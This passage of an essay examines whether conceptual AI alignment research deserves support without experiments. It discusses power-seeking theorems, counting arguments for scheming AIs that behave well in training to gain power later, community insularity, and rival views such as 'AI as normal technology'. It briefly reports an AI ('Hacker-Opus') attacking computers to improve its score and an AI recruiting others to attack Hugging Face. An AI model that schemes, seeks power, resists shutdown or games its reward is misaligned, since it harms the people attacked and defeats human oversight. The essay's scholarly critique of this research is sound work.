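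Now suppose an agent that cares only about the long run comes to a fork. Left leads to permanent shutdown, and right leads to a room with three exits, each to a different permanent state. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four final states, and in 18 of them the largest reward is on the right. Turning right is therefore optimal for three quarters of these goals. The general theorem covers far more complicated environments, as long as the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other.

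The reasoning is hard to fault, and it's a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism. An agent with no survival instinct would still usually do better by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state and avoiding it leaves more states available. But Turner and colleagues claim fairly little about actual AI. They propose optimal policies as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents, leave the extension to trained systems for future work, and make no claims about when AI might seek power on a large scale.

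*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) made part of that extension by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its theorem assumes only that somebody could redirect the agent from one outcome to another by changing a parameter, such as its goal. Theorists had noticed a weakness in the first result and repaired it with a more general one. But the new theorem still concerns what happens for most settings of the parameter, so it leaves open how developers choose goals in practice, as Shimi said of the first theorem.

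The philosophical paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reconstructs the model and argues that the theorem does not support a more worrying thesis, which it labels "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". The fork illustrates a possible reason. The agent that turns right seeks power in Turner's sense, but it only stays switched on. To conclude that it would harm anyone, one would have to add people and their property to the model and show that taking that property serves most of the agent's likely goals.

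Turner has also criticised how people use his theorems. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and does not usually produce an agent that pursues reward. If he is right, an agent that behaves optimally for its reward function is a poor model of a trained network, even though every step in the proof is correct. His alternative is also a claim about training, so it needs evidence too. Hacker-Opus attacked other computers to get a better score, which suggests that training can sometimes produce something close to a reward-seeker.

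### Counting possible schemers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a less formal argument of the same kind in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He uses "schemer" to mean a system that behaves well in training only because doing so will help it gain power later. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, but relatively few goals are ones its developers wanted. So if training selects a system that scores well, the argument goes, that system is probably a schemer rather than one that behaves well for the right reasons.

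Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argued that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything general. Suppose a network learns to label ten pictures as cats or dogs and then sees twenty new ones. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label the new pictures that are compatible with the first ten labels, and only one is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would do no better than chance on the new pictures, but real networks often do well. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possibilities provides no evidence about which ones training will produce.

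Evan Hubinger answered that they should have counted settings of a network's weights. Many more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks will generalise. He thinks the argument for scheming should also count this way. This is a good reply to the example of the pictures, but it replaces the original argument with one that depends on whether schemers are simple in the relevant sense. Carlsmith himself preferred a vaguer argument that people should take scheming seriously because many goals would lead to it and nobody knows which goals training will produce. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for advanced, goal-directed systems trained by fairly ordinary methods. Someone could accept this argument and still think the number is little better than a guess.

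A commenter on *My research methodology* reports a similar objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that such arguments only measure the space of possible designs. The commenter pointed out that most possible bridges would fall down at once, yet anyone could make money by betting that a newly finished bridge will stand. Another commenter replied that the comparison assumes somebody can sketch a bridge that would stay up, and that nobody can yet do this for AI. A third asked whether bridges hadn't fallen down quite often before engineers had good models. The bridge comparison doesn't settle the matter for either side, because how much a count of possible designs should worry anyone depends on the designers' skill, which the count doesn't measure.

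### Bad inferences and bad assumptions

Belrose and Pope ran no new experiment, but their objection works only because people have observed neural networks generalising. Without that evidence, somebody could have accepted the absurd conclusion about the pictures as well. Proofs and counterexamples can correct an inference within a formal model, but they usually cannot correct the assumption that the model describes real systems.

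Christiano compares his method with the early days of cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an attacker might learn a secret and gradually turned them into precise definitions of security. The comparison also illustrates the limits of proof. Cryptographers can now prove that some ciphers are secure under such a definition, given certain assumptions. Attackers have nevertheless recovered secret keys by measuring how long a device took to calculate or how much power it used. The proofs were correct, but checking them would not have revealed the problem, because the definition did not mention time or electricity.

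Reasoning can sometimes show that an assumption is impossible. For example, Christiano's computer could not have simulated itself down to the last atom. But Turner's two pictures of training, one in which networks end up pursuing reward and one in which they don't, are both coherent. Somebody has to look at trained networks to find out which is closer to the truth.

This gives critics of conceptual research a better objection than its lack of experiments. Without disputing the theorems, they can ask why anyone should think the definitions fit any AI that developers are likely to build. A mathematician who is only pursuing the idea can postpone that question, but she can't cite the theorem as evidence of danger until she answers it.

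### Paying for theorems

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety, had to judge the relevance of agent foundations when considering grants to MIRI. In 2016, its technical advisers and several outside academics reviewed some of MIRI's papers. On the whole, they thought MIRI had made limited progress and doubted that the agenda would do much to reduce risk from AI. The foundation published its strong reservations about the research but still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it valued MIRI's other contributions to the field.

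In 2017, the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A major reason was that a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. By then it was also funding more AI safety work elsewhere, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of one approach. Most of its advisers were still sceptical. The foundation concluded only that MIRI's research had a reasonable chance of turning out to be extremely valuable, which is a judgement about what is worth pursuing.

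So one theorem helped raise MIRI's annual support from this funder to two and a half times its previous level. This was defensible, since a good theorem is evidence that its authors can do difficult work. But a reviewer can judge whether a theorem is deep much more easily than whether it will ever be relevant to a dangerous AI, and logical induction did little to answer the advisers' doubts about that. Critics would also have wanted more than one enthusiastic reviewer.

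MIRI eventually judged its work more harshly than the funder had. At the end of 2020, it reported that the newer research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, it wrote that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it made policy and communications its priorities. Its leaders reached this conclusion by comparing their progress with the speed of AI development, not because anyone had refuted a theorem or run a decisive experiment. This shows that theorists can abandon a plan without experimental results, although the same leaders stayed confident in the threat-model arguments that had motivated it.

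### A comparison with string theory

Physicists have had a similar argument about string theory, which is very hard to test because its most distinctive effects should appear at energies far beyond any existing accelerator. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists can still have reasons to trust it. They have looked hard for alternatives and found none, the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain, and earlier theories in particle physics with similar advantages went on to pass experimental tests. The physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk objected in *Nature* in 2014 that exempting elegant theories from experimental testing would undermine science.

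The two sides are a little closer than this suggests. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019), in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*, point out that even a strong advocate of non-empirical assessment thinks it should ideally be temporary. They apply the same standard to the idea that there are many universes. Nobody can falsify the general idea, but a specific version might predict traces in the radiation left over from the early universe, and they urge supporters to develop such versions.

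Dawid's reasons would support agent foundations less than they support string theory. The few dozen people working on agent foundations have not searched for alternatives as hard as generations of physicists have. The field also has no track record of equally promising theories of ideal agency correctly predicting how AI systems would behave. The remaining reason, unexpected explanatory success, does apply to logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the variety of desirable properties that follow from their single criterion as evidence that it captures part of good reasoning. That is a respectable argument for the definition, but it gives no reason to expect a trained network to satisfy it.

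## Whether the alignment community takes correction from outside

When no experiment can show whether a definition fits real AI systems, the researchers who proposed it depend on critics to tell them if it doesn't. People who never shared the assumptions behind the definition are the most likely to notice, and a common complaint is that alignment researchers don't listen to such people. The complaint is about institutions, and whether it is fair is a separate question from whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about extinction, because an isolated group can still reach a true conclusion.

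Isolation does reduce how much a group's agreement is worth. Suppose fifty researchers each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

50 / (1 + 49ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the fifty researchers count as eight or nine independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same essays and argue mostly with each other, they count as two. No good estimate of ρ exists for alignment researchers, but several people have described habits that would raise it.

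### Habits that could close a field

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, study what holds the AI safety community together by looking at four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. In their opening example, the people who teach a computer science student about AI safety also shape her career. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums, then takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading forum posts about making them safe.

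Recruitment of this kind selects for agreement. Students who find the arguments unconvincing will tend to drop out at each stage, so most of those who remain will be convinced, whether or not the arguments are good. Wentworth used a similar selection effect to explain why so few researchers work on the hardest problems, and selection explains equally well why the people who stay in alignment believe the arguments.

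Hiring can narrow the group further. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes Altair on choosing people for Dovetail. He found it much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. That is sensible for a tiny group with little time, but if every small group does it, strangers will struggle to get in anywhere.

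Shared funders are another alleged cause. Most nonprofits in the field depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The largest, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and the time of the article. A researcher who expects to need its money next year has a reason not to criticize it, even if nobody there would mind. The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so Coefficient funds some criticism of its own influence. Barnett thinks people overestimate the effect of money on opinions, and that people's social group matters far more.

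The other two mechanisms concern how researchers publish. Many post their work on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, instead of sending it to a journal. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum. An author has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong. In 2023, David Krueger, an academic who works on AI, reported why researchers outside universities avoided the usual machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that sort of paper, and were too busy.

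Replies on the forums are fast, detailed and public, whereas review at even a quick conference takes about three months. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and one major conference has condemned reviewers who have ChatGPT write their reviews. But an editor can require an author to answer a hostile outsider, while on a forum the outsider has to choose to take part and the author can ignore her.

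A private vocabulary makes outside critics less likely to come forward. Somebody who wants to criticise work on mesa-optimisers first has to learn what they are, usually from people who worry about them, and may then state her objections in terms that concede much of the argument, as Mill warned. Different terms also make earlier work harder to find. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't take part in mainstream venues. That complaint is about experimenters, who have at least as many colleagues in universities as the theorists do.

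Outsiders can miss the community's work too. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although it calls them central platforms for some communities. Someone who learned about AI safety only from such a review would hardly know that agent foundations research existed.

Ahmed and colleagues show how the alignment community could become closed, but not that it is more closed than others, because they chose to describe it in depth rather than explore parallel communities. Particle physicists also have a private vocabulary and a few large funders, and they tend to hire each other's students. Without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether the alignment community is unusually closed or just small and young.

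### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examine how often researchers in AI safety write papers with researchers in AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from the 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group, compared with about 51 percent if authors were paired at random.

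The isolation was mutual. Safety researchers did 73.5 percent of their collaborating with each other, and ethics researchers 68.2 percent. (Both figures are lower than 83.1 because a collaboration across the divide counts against each group but only once in the total.)

The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation excludes everyone who published in both areas. Roytburg and Miller class 51 percent of these authors as "mixed", so the striking figure seems to cover only the two ends of the field and leave out the half in the middle. But "mixed" is a loose label, since a safety researcher could be put in that group because of a single keyword about fairness.

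A bigger problem with using the study to judge alignment theory is that it excludes preprints and forum posts, so it can include very little agent foundations work. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of whether people accept correction, because few people write papers with their critics, and a theorist who always publishes alone could still answer every objection she receives.

### Ten papers without an outside check

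Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure checking more directly. Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, took ten alignment papers and recorded whether each one did five things that a careful reader might want:

| Marker | Papers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported worst cases or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 | 16.8 to 68.7 percent |
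| Met his standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8 to 40.4 percent |
| Cited independent verification of its central claim | 0 of 10 | 0 to 27.8 percent |
| Discussed its limitations or remaining risks | 9 of 10 | 59.6 to 98.2 percent |
| Met his standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8 to 40.4 percent |

Independent verification could be a replication, an audit by a third party or an attempt by an outside team to break the result. None of the papers cited any. When the count is zero, the upper end of the interval depends only on the number of papers, n:

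1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 27.8 percent

So ten papers are enough to suggest that the practice isn't common, but not to show that it is almost unknown. Navaie plans a full study of at least thirty papers, but even if thirty papers all scored zero, the upper limit would be about 11 percent.

Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and he warns that this means nobody can assess how reliable the coding is. The full study will have a second coder, but that won't fix a problem with the marker. Other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, so a paper whose central claim three rival laboratories confirmed the following year would still score zero. The pilot therefore shows that authors seldom arrange an outside check before publishing, but it is weaker evidence about whether anybody checks their work later. It also has no control group. Navaie says independent replications are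 uncommon in mainstream AI, so ten ordinary machine learning papers might have scored no better.

The pilot is most useful to the dispute over speculative research because the papers he sampled came from experimental subfields. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. If their authors rarely get an outside check, then weak checking isn't limited to people who write about ideal agents, and making those people run experiments wouldn't fix it. A funder who insisted on machine learning results could easily end up with more papers that nobody outside the team had tried to refute.

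An outsider can check an experiment by running the code again, though this helps only if someone does it. A proof is easier to check, since doing so requires neither computers nor access to a company's models. Informal threat-model arguments are the hardest to check because there is no agreed procedure for it.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles as a remedy. Some, such as releasing data and trained models before publication, suit only experiments. Others would apply to theory with little change. Researchers would have to match the strength of each claim to its support, label conjecture clearly, publish hostile reviews alongside the paper and reward people who find flaws. They would also have to commission at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim. The equivalent for a threat-model argument might be to pay a skeptic to spend three months looking for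 its weakest step, and then to publish whatever she wrote.

In a trial on eight papers, coders applied the code fairly consistently (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This does not show that papers with high scores are more often right. The word "commission" also raises the worry about funders again, because a critic paid by the same foundation as the author is independent of the author but not of the foundation.

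### How the forums receive hostile essays

The community's defenders can point out that its forums host many attacks on it. Pope published his objections to Yudkowsky on LessWrong. Barnett made his complaint about missing predictions in a comment on MIRI's statement of its strategy, and got long, mostly serious replies. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the Mechanize essay there in January 2026, and it scored 108 points even though Barnett and colleagues compare the field's best-known figures to theologians in it.

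However, people usually vote for a forum post because they think it is worth reading, and the discussion under this one was less impressive. Much of it was about whether Mechanize's founders or MIRI's staff had the worse financial motives. A comment in defence of MIRI's salaries scored 37 points, while one on whether the case for danger needs AI preferences to be alien scored 12. Eight days after the essay appeared, Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter who admired it, regretted that only one person had addressed its substance. Better replies came later, including the argument that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. Another late reply said that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence in his early essays, though he could have anticipated it without answering it.

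The clearest concession in the thread came from the critics' side. Bouchard had defended the essay's focus on one book but came to agree that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute everyone who works on AI safety.

It is harder to find cases where outside criticism changed the community's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on the comparison with evolution in their 2025 book, more than two years after Pope had explained his objections to it. According to Bouchard, the philosopher William MacAskill and the writer Clara Collier both complained that the book took too little account of a decade of progress in deep learning. Repeating an argument isn't closed-minded if one has a good answer to the objection, but a reader would have trouble telling whether Pope had made any difference to Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

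Yudkowsky answered the charge that he never changes his mind, or can't afford to, by listing two times he sharply changed MIRI's mission. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards powerful AI, that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical alignment work would not be finished in time, and MIRI mostly switched to warning people. He also said that somebody had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind again. These are real changes, and the second meant admitting that much of MIRI's research had not worked. But both times he became more worried, and he credits neither change to an outside critic.

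The wider field has changed much more than MIRI has. Most alignment researchers now experiment on language models, which hardly anyone did ten years ago. The most likely reason is that language models appeared and companies began paying people to study them. Critics had been asking for experiments, but the change is better evidence that researchers respond to new technology and money than that they respond to criticism.

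Open Philanthropy asked outside academics to review MIRI's papers, which a closed institution would not have done. But the reviewers' doubts did not stop MIRI, which gave up the research years later for its own reasons.

### Which outsiders Feyerabend had in mind

Feyerabend wanted critics from another tradition to provide a contrast, but few of the critics who do well on the forums come from one. Pope works on alignment himself. Barnett describes himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to speed AI up. Both know the community's vocabulary and already accept that AI could transform the world. Their reception shows that the community will argue about its conclusions with critics who share this background.

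Ahmed and colleagues are closer to what Feyerabend wanted, because they study the community as other scholars might study a laboratory or a church. When someone else posted their abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the comments were about readability. One reader couldn't find the main point among the large blocks of text, and another comment was a recommendation to reformat abstracts. The contrast with the Mechanize thread is suggestive, but it would be unfair to make much of it, since a description of how a community works gives its members less to rebut than an argument that they are mistaken.

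Machine learning academics are the outsiders people most often mention as possible correctors of the alignment community, but some are reluctant to take on that role. Krueger told LessWrong users that their unsubstantiated claims lead established researchers to place them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people are most confident and know least. A researcher who thinks this will probably not write a careful reply.

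Mainstream computer science may not be a neutral judge either. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose editors argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). If they are right, a theorist who left the forums for the big conferences would still have blind spots, though different ones. Feyerabend would probably have advised her to take part in both and to talk to people outside them.

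His standard also distinguishes being independent of a company from being independent of the field. METR was independent of OpenAI when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and would count as a third party under Navaie's code. But according to Transformer, METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from organisations tied to effective altruism. Such investigators are well placed to discover that a company has misreported what its agents did, but less likely to notice if everyone in the field, themselves included, is describing the agents' behaviour in a misleading way. Summerfield and colleagues raised the second worry when they compared research on scheming with research on talking apes.

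By this standard, the community is reasonably good at criticising itself but rather bad at finding outside views to contrast with its own. Feyerabend would have said the same of most sciences. This weakness matters more here because anyone who uses his argument to protect conceptual alignment work from contrary evidence also takes on the duties he attached to it, including addressing outsiders.

### What would count as evidence of insulation

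Most of the evidence so far consists of anecdotes and co-author networks. Better data would not be very hard to collect, and citations are an obvious place to start. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?*, a post that mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers, suggested adding an analysis of who cites whom. For conceptual work, that analysis would have to include forum posts and their links. If agent foundations researchers seldom cited philosophers or economists who work on the same problems about rational choice, that would suggest insulation, especially if researchers in another field of a few dozen people cited outsiders more. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they are a noisy signal of how people receive an idea. Somebody would have to read a sample of them, since a citation can be merely polite or even dismissive.

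Records of researchers changing their minds would be more informative. Researchers could write down how likely they think each step of Soares's argument is, read the best available criticism, and estimate again a month later. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with experts in the field, includes a related question about the community's biggest mistakes. But the interviewees were insiders looking back, so it is hard to tell what changed their minds.

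A community that rejects nineteen out of twenty outside criticisms may be closed-minded, or it may receive a lot of bad criticism. One way to tell which is to look at disputes that events have since settled. Commenters recall that Yudkowsky once dismissed neural networks. If they remember correctly, the outsiders who disagreed with him were right, and a historian could find out how early they said so, what reply they got and how long the rest of the community took to agree with them. One dispute proves little, and a larger sample would have to include disputes the outsiders lost.

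An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly. Two groups of researchers would rate the same twenty criticisms of alignment theories, with one group told they came from a respected alignment researcher and the other told they came from an academic they had never heard of. If both groups rated the criticisms about equally, the outsiders' poor record would have more to do with what they say. If the criticisms persuaded people only when attributed to the insider, the complaint about insulation would be right.

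## Whether the same defence covers rivals and critics

Alignment researchers who ask for patience with a theory that has no experiments behind it have to decide whether its opponents deserve the same patience. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone, because none exists. But nobody can experiment on a harmless one either. The symmetry argument is short:

1. Nobody should dismiss a theory about future AI systems merely because it lacks experimental support, since nobody can experiment on systems that do not exist.
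2. Theories that say those systems will be safe, or will never become very powerful, are also theories about future AI systems.
3. So nobody should dismiss those theories merely because they lack experimental support.

Feyerabend would have accepted this, not only out of fairness but because he thought people can use rival theories to find faults in the theory they already hold. A theory that denies the danger can do this for someone who believes the danger is real. An alignment researcher who protects her own theory and dismisses its rivals is practising tenacity without proliferation, which Oriti called dogmatism.

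Under this argument, both sides may pursue their theories, but that does not make the theories equally likely. A vague theory from either side still deserves less credit than a precise one when both turn out right.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known rival is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to both utopian and dystopian predictions about AI because these "treat it akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

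Their main argument is about speed. Narayanan, in a slide deck also called *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and building products from their spread through society. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. People who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and highly personalised software for everyone would come later still. He sees a big gap between models and products, and says that evaluations of a model don't show whether the products are useful. If each stage takes time, people have longer to notice problems and respond than they would expect from a chart of model abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

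Narayanan and Kapoor have no experiments on very advanced AI. They rely on the history of earlier technologies such as electricity, and they need a theory of what makes a technology spread slowly to apply that history to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares need a theory to draw conclusions about a superintelligence from today's models. Both sides lack what Feyerabend called an auxiliary science. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which is a philosophical claim that no benchmark could establish. Requiring machine learning results from everybody would therefore exclude much of the sceptics' most popular essay as well as agent foundations.

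So the essay easily merits further work. Narayanan and Kapoor are doing that work. They published a companion guide in September 2025, and a book is forthcoming. But they explain in a note to readers that the essay states a worldview instead of defending a proposition, and a worldview can fit many different outcomes. If electricity was normal, then AI could transform every industry and still be normal. Critics who complain that threat-model arguments are compatible with everything should ask how quickly firms would have to adopt AI, or how much control people would have to lose, before Narayanan and Kapoor called AI abnormal. Their claims about speed are the easiest to check, because people can compare them with adoption figures every year.

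It is harder to tell which theory the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports. A supporter could call it a security failure that better containment would have prevented. An opponent could answer that the AI got 700 others to help it attack a company, which no power station has ever done. Either description is easy to give afterwards, so settling the question would require earlier forecasts from both sides.

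*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people, including the post's author, would like it to be true. Perhaps they would, but Barnett and colleagues explain the fear of AI by comparing it to religion, and neither explanation establishes who is right. The argument over evidence is more useful. One commenter complained that the post repeated an earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, and the post's author answered that it was interesting to see some of the same points made with different evidence a year later. Feyerabend would surely have agreed, since one purpose of tenacity is to give ideas more time.

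### Human-like motives

Barnett and colleagues think training resembles a child's upbringing and expect it to produce systems with recognisably human motives. Because training already exists, the excuse that the systems do not exist yet is weaker for this theory, and equally so for the rival theory of alien drives. Researchers can look for either kind of motive in current models, and the remaining doubt is whether the results would carry over to much stronger ones. A defender who says that a friendly chatbot proves little about a superintelligence must also say this about a chatbot obsessed with spirals.

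Speculation about benign motives also has a more limited use. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* replies to philosophers who argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals, and will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Svarc answers that neither conflict nor a desire for power need end in destruction. Nation-states pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and get into serious conflicts, yet this alone gives little reason to think that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest.

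Svarc says the philosophers would need a much stronger premise to reach the alarming conclusion: that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity. They don't argue for it. Svarc suggests that advanced systems might instead have several goals, including deferring to people, avoiding violent conflict or following certain procedures.

No experiment shows that future systems will want any of this, and Svarc calls all such claims speculative. The suggestion is still legitimate, because Svarc uses it only to show that an argument predicting destruction leaves a possibility open. A company that used it to reassure the public would need evidence that the possibility was likely. Christiano uses speculation in the opposite direction when he rejects a training algorithm because he can tell a plausible story in which it fails. One plausible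 story is enough to defeat a proof of either safety or doom, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion.

### An amateur's solution

A retired engineer might write to an alignment group to announce that he has solved the alignment problem. He proposes that developers train an AI to predict what its users would approve of after a year's reflection, and to act accordingly. He has no experiments to support this and has never worked in the field.

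Feyerabend would not have excluded him. In a passage Lloyd quotes, he invites "experts and laymen, professionals and dilettanti" to contribute, and elsewhere he is willing to take ideas from incompetents and madmen. Alignment researchers could not easily demand credentials anyway, since Yudkowsky has no degree.

The invitation probably covers less than the engineer wants. He may work on his plan and publish it, but nobody has to believe it. *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick* describes emails its writer gets from people with theories of everything. He is happy to listen, but wants data before believing them. He also jokingly offers to withhold judgement for two centuries, because the first scientists needed about that long to prove their worth. Such a wait would be a real difficulty for the engineer, because a solution is useful only if developers rely on it when they build something. When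 he calls his idea a solution, he is asking others to accept it, and pluralism doesn't entitle anyone to acceptance. The same is true of a professional who announces a solution.

He isn't entitled to four hours of an expert's time either. If a group received 500 such letters a year and spent that long on each, reading them would be one person's full-time job. At fifteen minutes each, it would take about three weeks. The group could fairly use those fifteen minutes to ask every writer for the most plausible way their plan could fail and their answer to it. In the engineer's case, the AI might learn to influence what its users conclude during their year of reflection, so that they approve of whatever it prefers to do. If he revises the plan to deal with this, he is behaving like Feyerabend's respectable thinker, but if he resends the original letter without addressing the problem, the group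 can stop replying.

This test requires neither a degree nor an experiment. It would do established researchers no harm to take it as well.

### Which view is dominant?

Defenders of AI risk theories might reject the symmetry argument on the grounds that proliferation protects alternatives to the accepted view, and that theirs is the alternative, so the sceptics need no protection. Sceptics sometimes make the same argument for their own view. Which side is right depends on which view is accepted in the community being considered.

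Most alignment researchers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, because people who doubt it seldom stay in the field. Narayanan and Kapoor would be dissenters there. But Yudkowsky and Soares are also in a minority because they are nearly certain of extinction, and theorists who run no experiments are heavily outnumbered by people who work on language models. Agent foundations researchers therefore share the majority view that there is a danger but belong to a small minority in how they study it.

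In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that recent discussion of AI safety has narrowed to existential risk. They say this may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who don't believe in existential risk resist safety measures in general. They want an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic" conception of safety instead.

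To find out what researchers study, they searched two databases for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails because some of its training data are mislabelled. The least common was undesirable behaviour. Their examples of it, a paper on corrigibility and one on agents that can modify their own code, are both close to agent foundations.

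On this evidence, existential risk dominates the conversation much more than it dominates the peer-reviewed research. But the search terms partly produced that result, because a search for "robust" machine learning will find many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded forum posts and closed the search on 1 November 2023, so the review provides little evidence about 2026.

Their pluralism is also closer to a broad coalition than to what Feyerabend proposed. He wanted theories that contradict each other, whereas a paper about mislabelled pictures contradicts nothing Yudkowsky believes. A coalition could still help in Feyerabend's way if it brought in safety engineers from aviation or medicine, who learned what a safety argument looks like in a different tradition. But it might not help agent foundations, which could become an even smaller part of a bigger field.

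AI companies seem to work on the assumption that AI is dangerous but that developers can make it safe by testing and repairing it. This is a guess based on their behaviour, since they employ many alignment researchers and keep building more capable models. The assumption differs from both Yudkowsky's view and Narayanan's.

It is harder to tell what governments believe. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, government policy and investment have both followed the idea that AI is unprecedented and that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) will arrive soon. If that is right, Narayanan and Kapoor dissent from the prevailing view in government too. But an official who expects AI to be enormously powerful may conclude that her country should build it first. She need not believe that AI threatens human extinction, and no government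 has stopped AI development because of that risk.

Nobody in this dispute is the underdog everywhere, and Feyerabend thought that a view's claim to support could also change over time. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), he argues that science was a liberating force in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries because it competed with other powerful ideologies and limited their influence. He thought it lost this virtue by winning, because ideologies become dogmas "the moment the opposition is crushed". Yudkowsky's theory was the sort of alternative Feyerabend wanted to protect when hardly anyone worried about superintelligence, but among people who have all read Yudkowsky, it is the sceptic's view that needs protecting.

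### Higher stakes

Defenders could also say that wrongly ignoring the danger is worse than wrongly believing in it, because everyone may die in the first case, while people lose money and some useful technology in the second.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a respectable version of this point, and Biddle and Leuschner accept it in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough based on how serious a mistake would be. They should want stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. By the same reasoning, a company that declares its new AI safe needs better evidence than a critic who says it might not be.

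However, Rudner's argument is about how much evidence is enough, and it doesn't add any evidence. The seriousness of heart attacks doesn't make a drug more likely to cause them. The argument also gives no reason to discourage sceptics from working on their theories.

High stakes can even be a reason to pay sceptics. Assume that halting AI development would remove the danger at a cost of 80 units, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000. With a 10 percent risk, going ahead has an expected cost of 100, so the government should halt and lose 80. But say it can first fund a study that will move its estimate of the risk down to 5 percent or up to 15, with equal chances. If the estimate falls, the government goes ahead, at an expected cost of 50. If it rises, the government halts, at a cost of 80. The expected cost is now

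0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65

so the study is worth up to 15 units. If the halt and the catastrophe both cost ten times as much, the study would be worth ten times as much too. All of its value comes from the chance that the sceptics are right, because the government was going to halt anyway. The calculation does assume that the study finishes in time and that the researchers would report either result.

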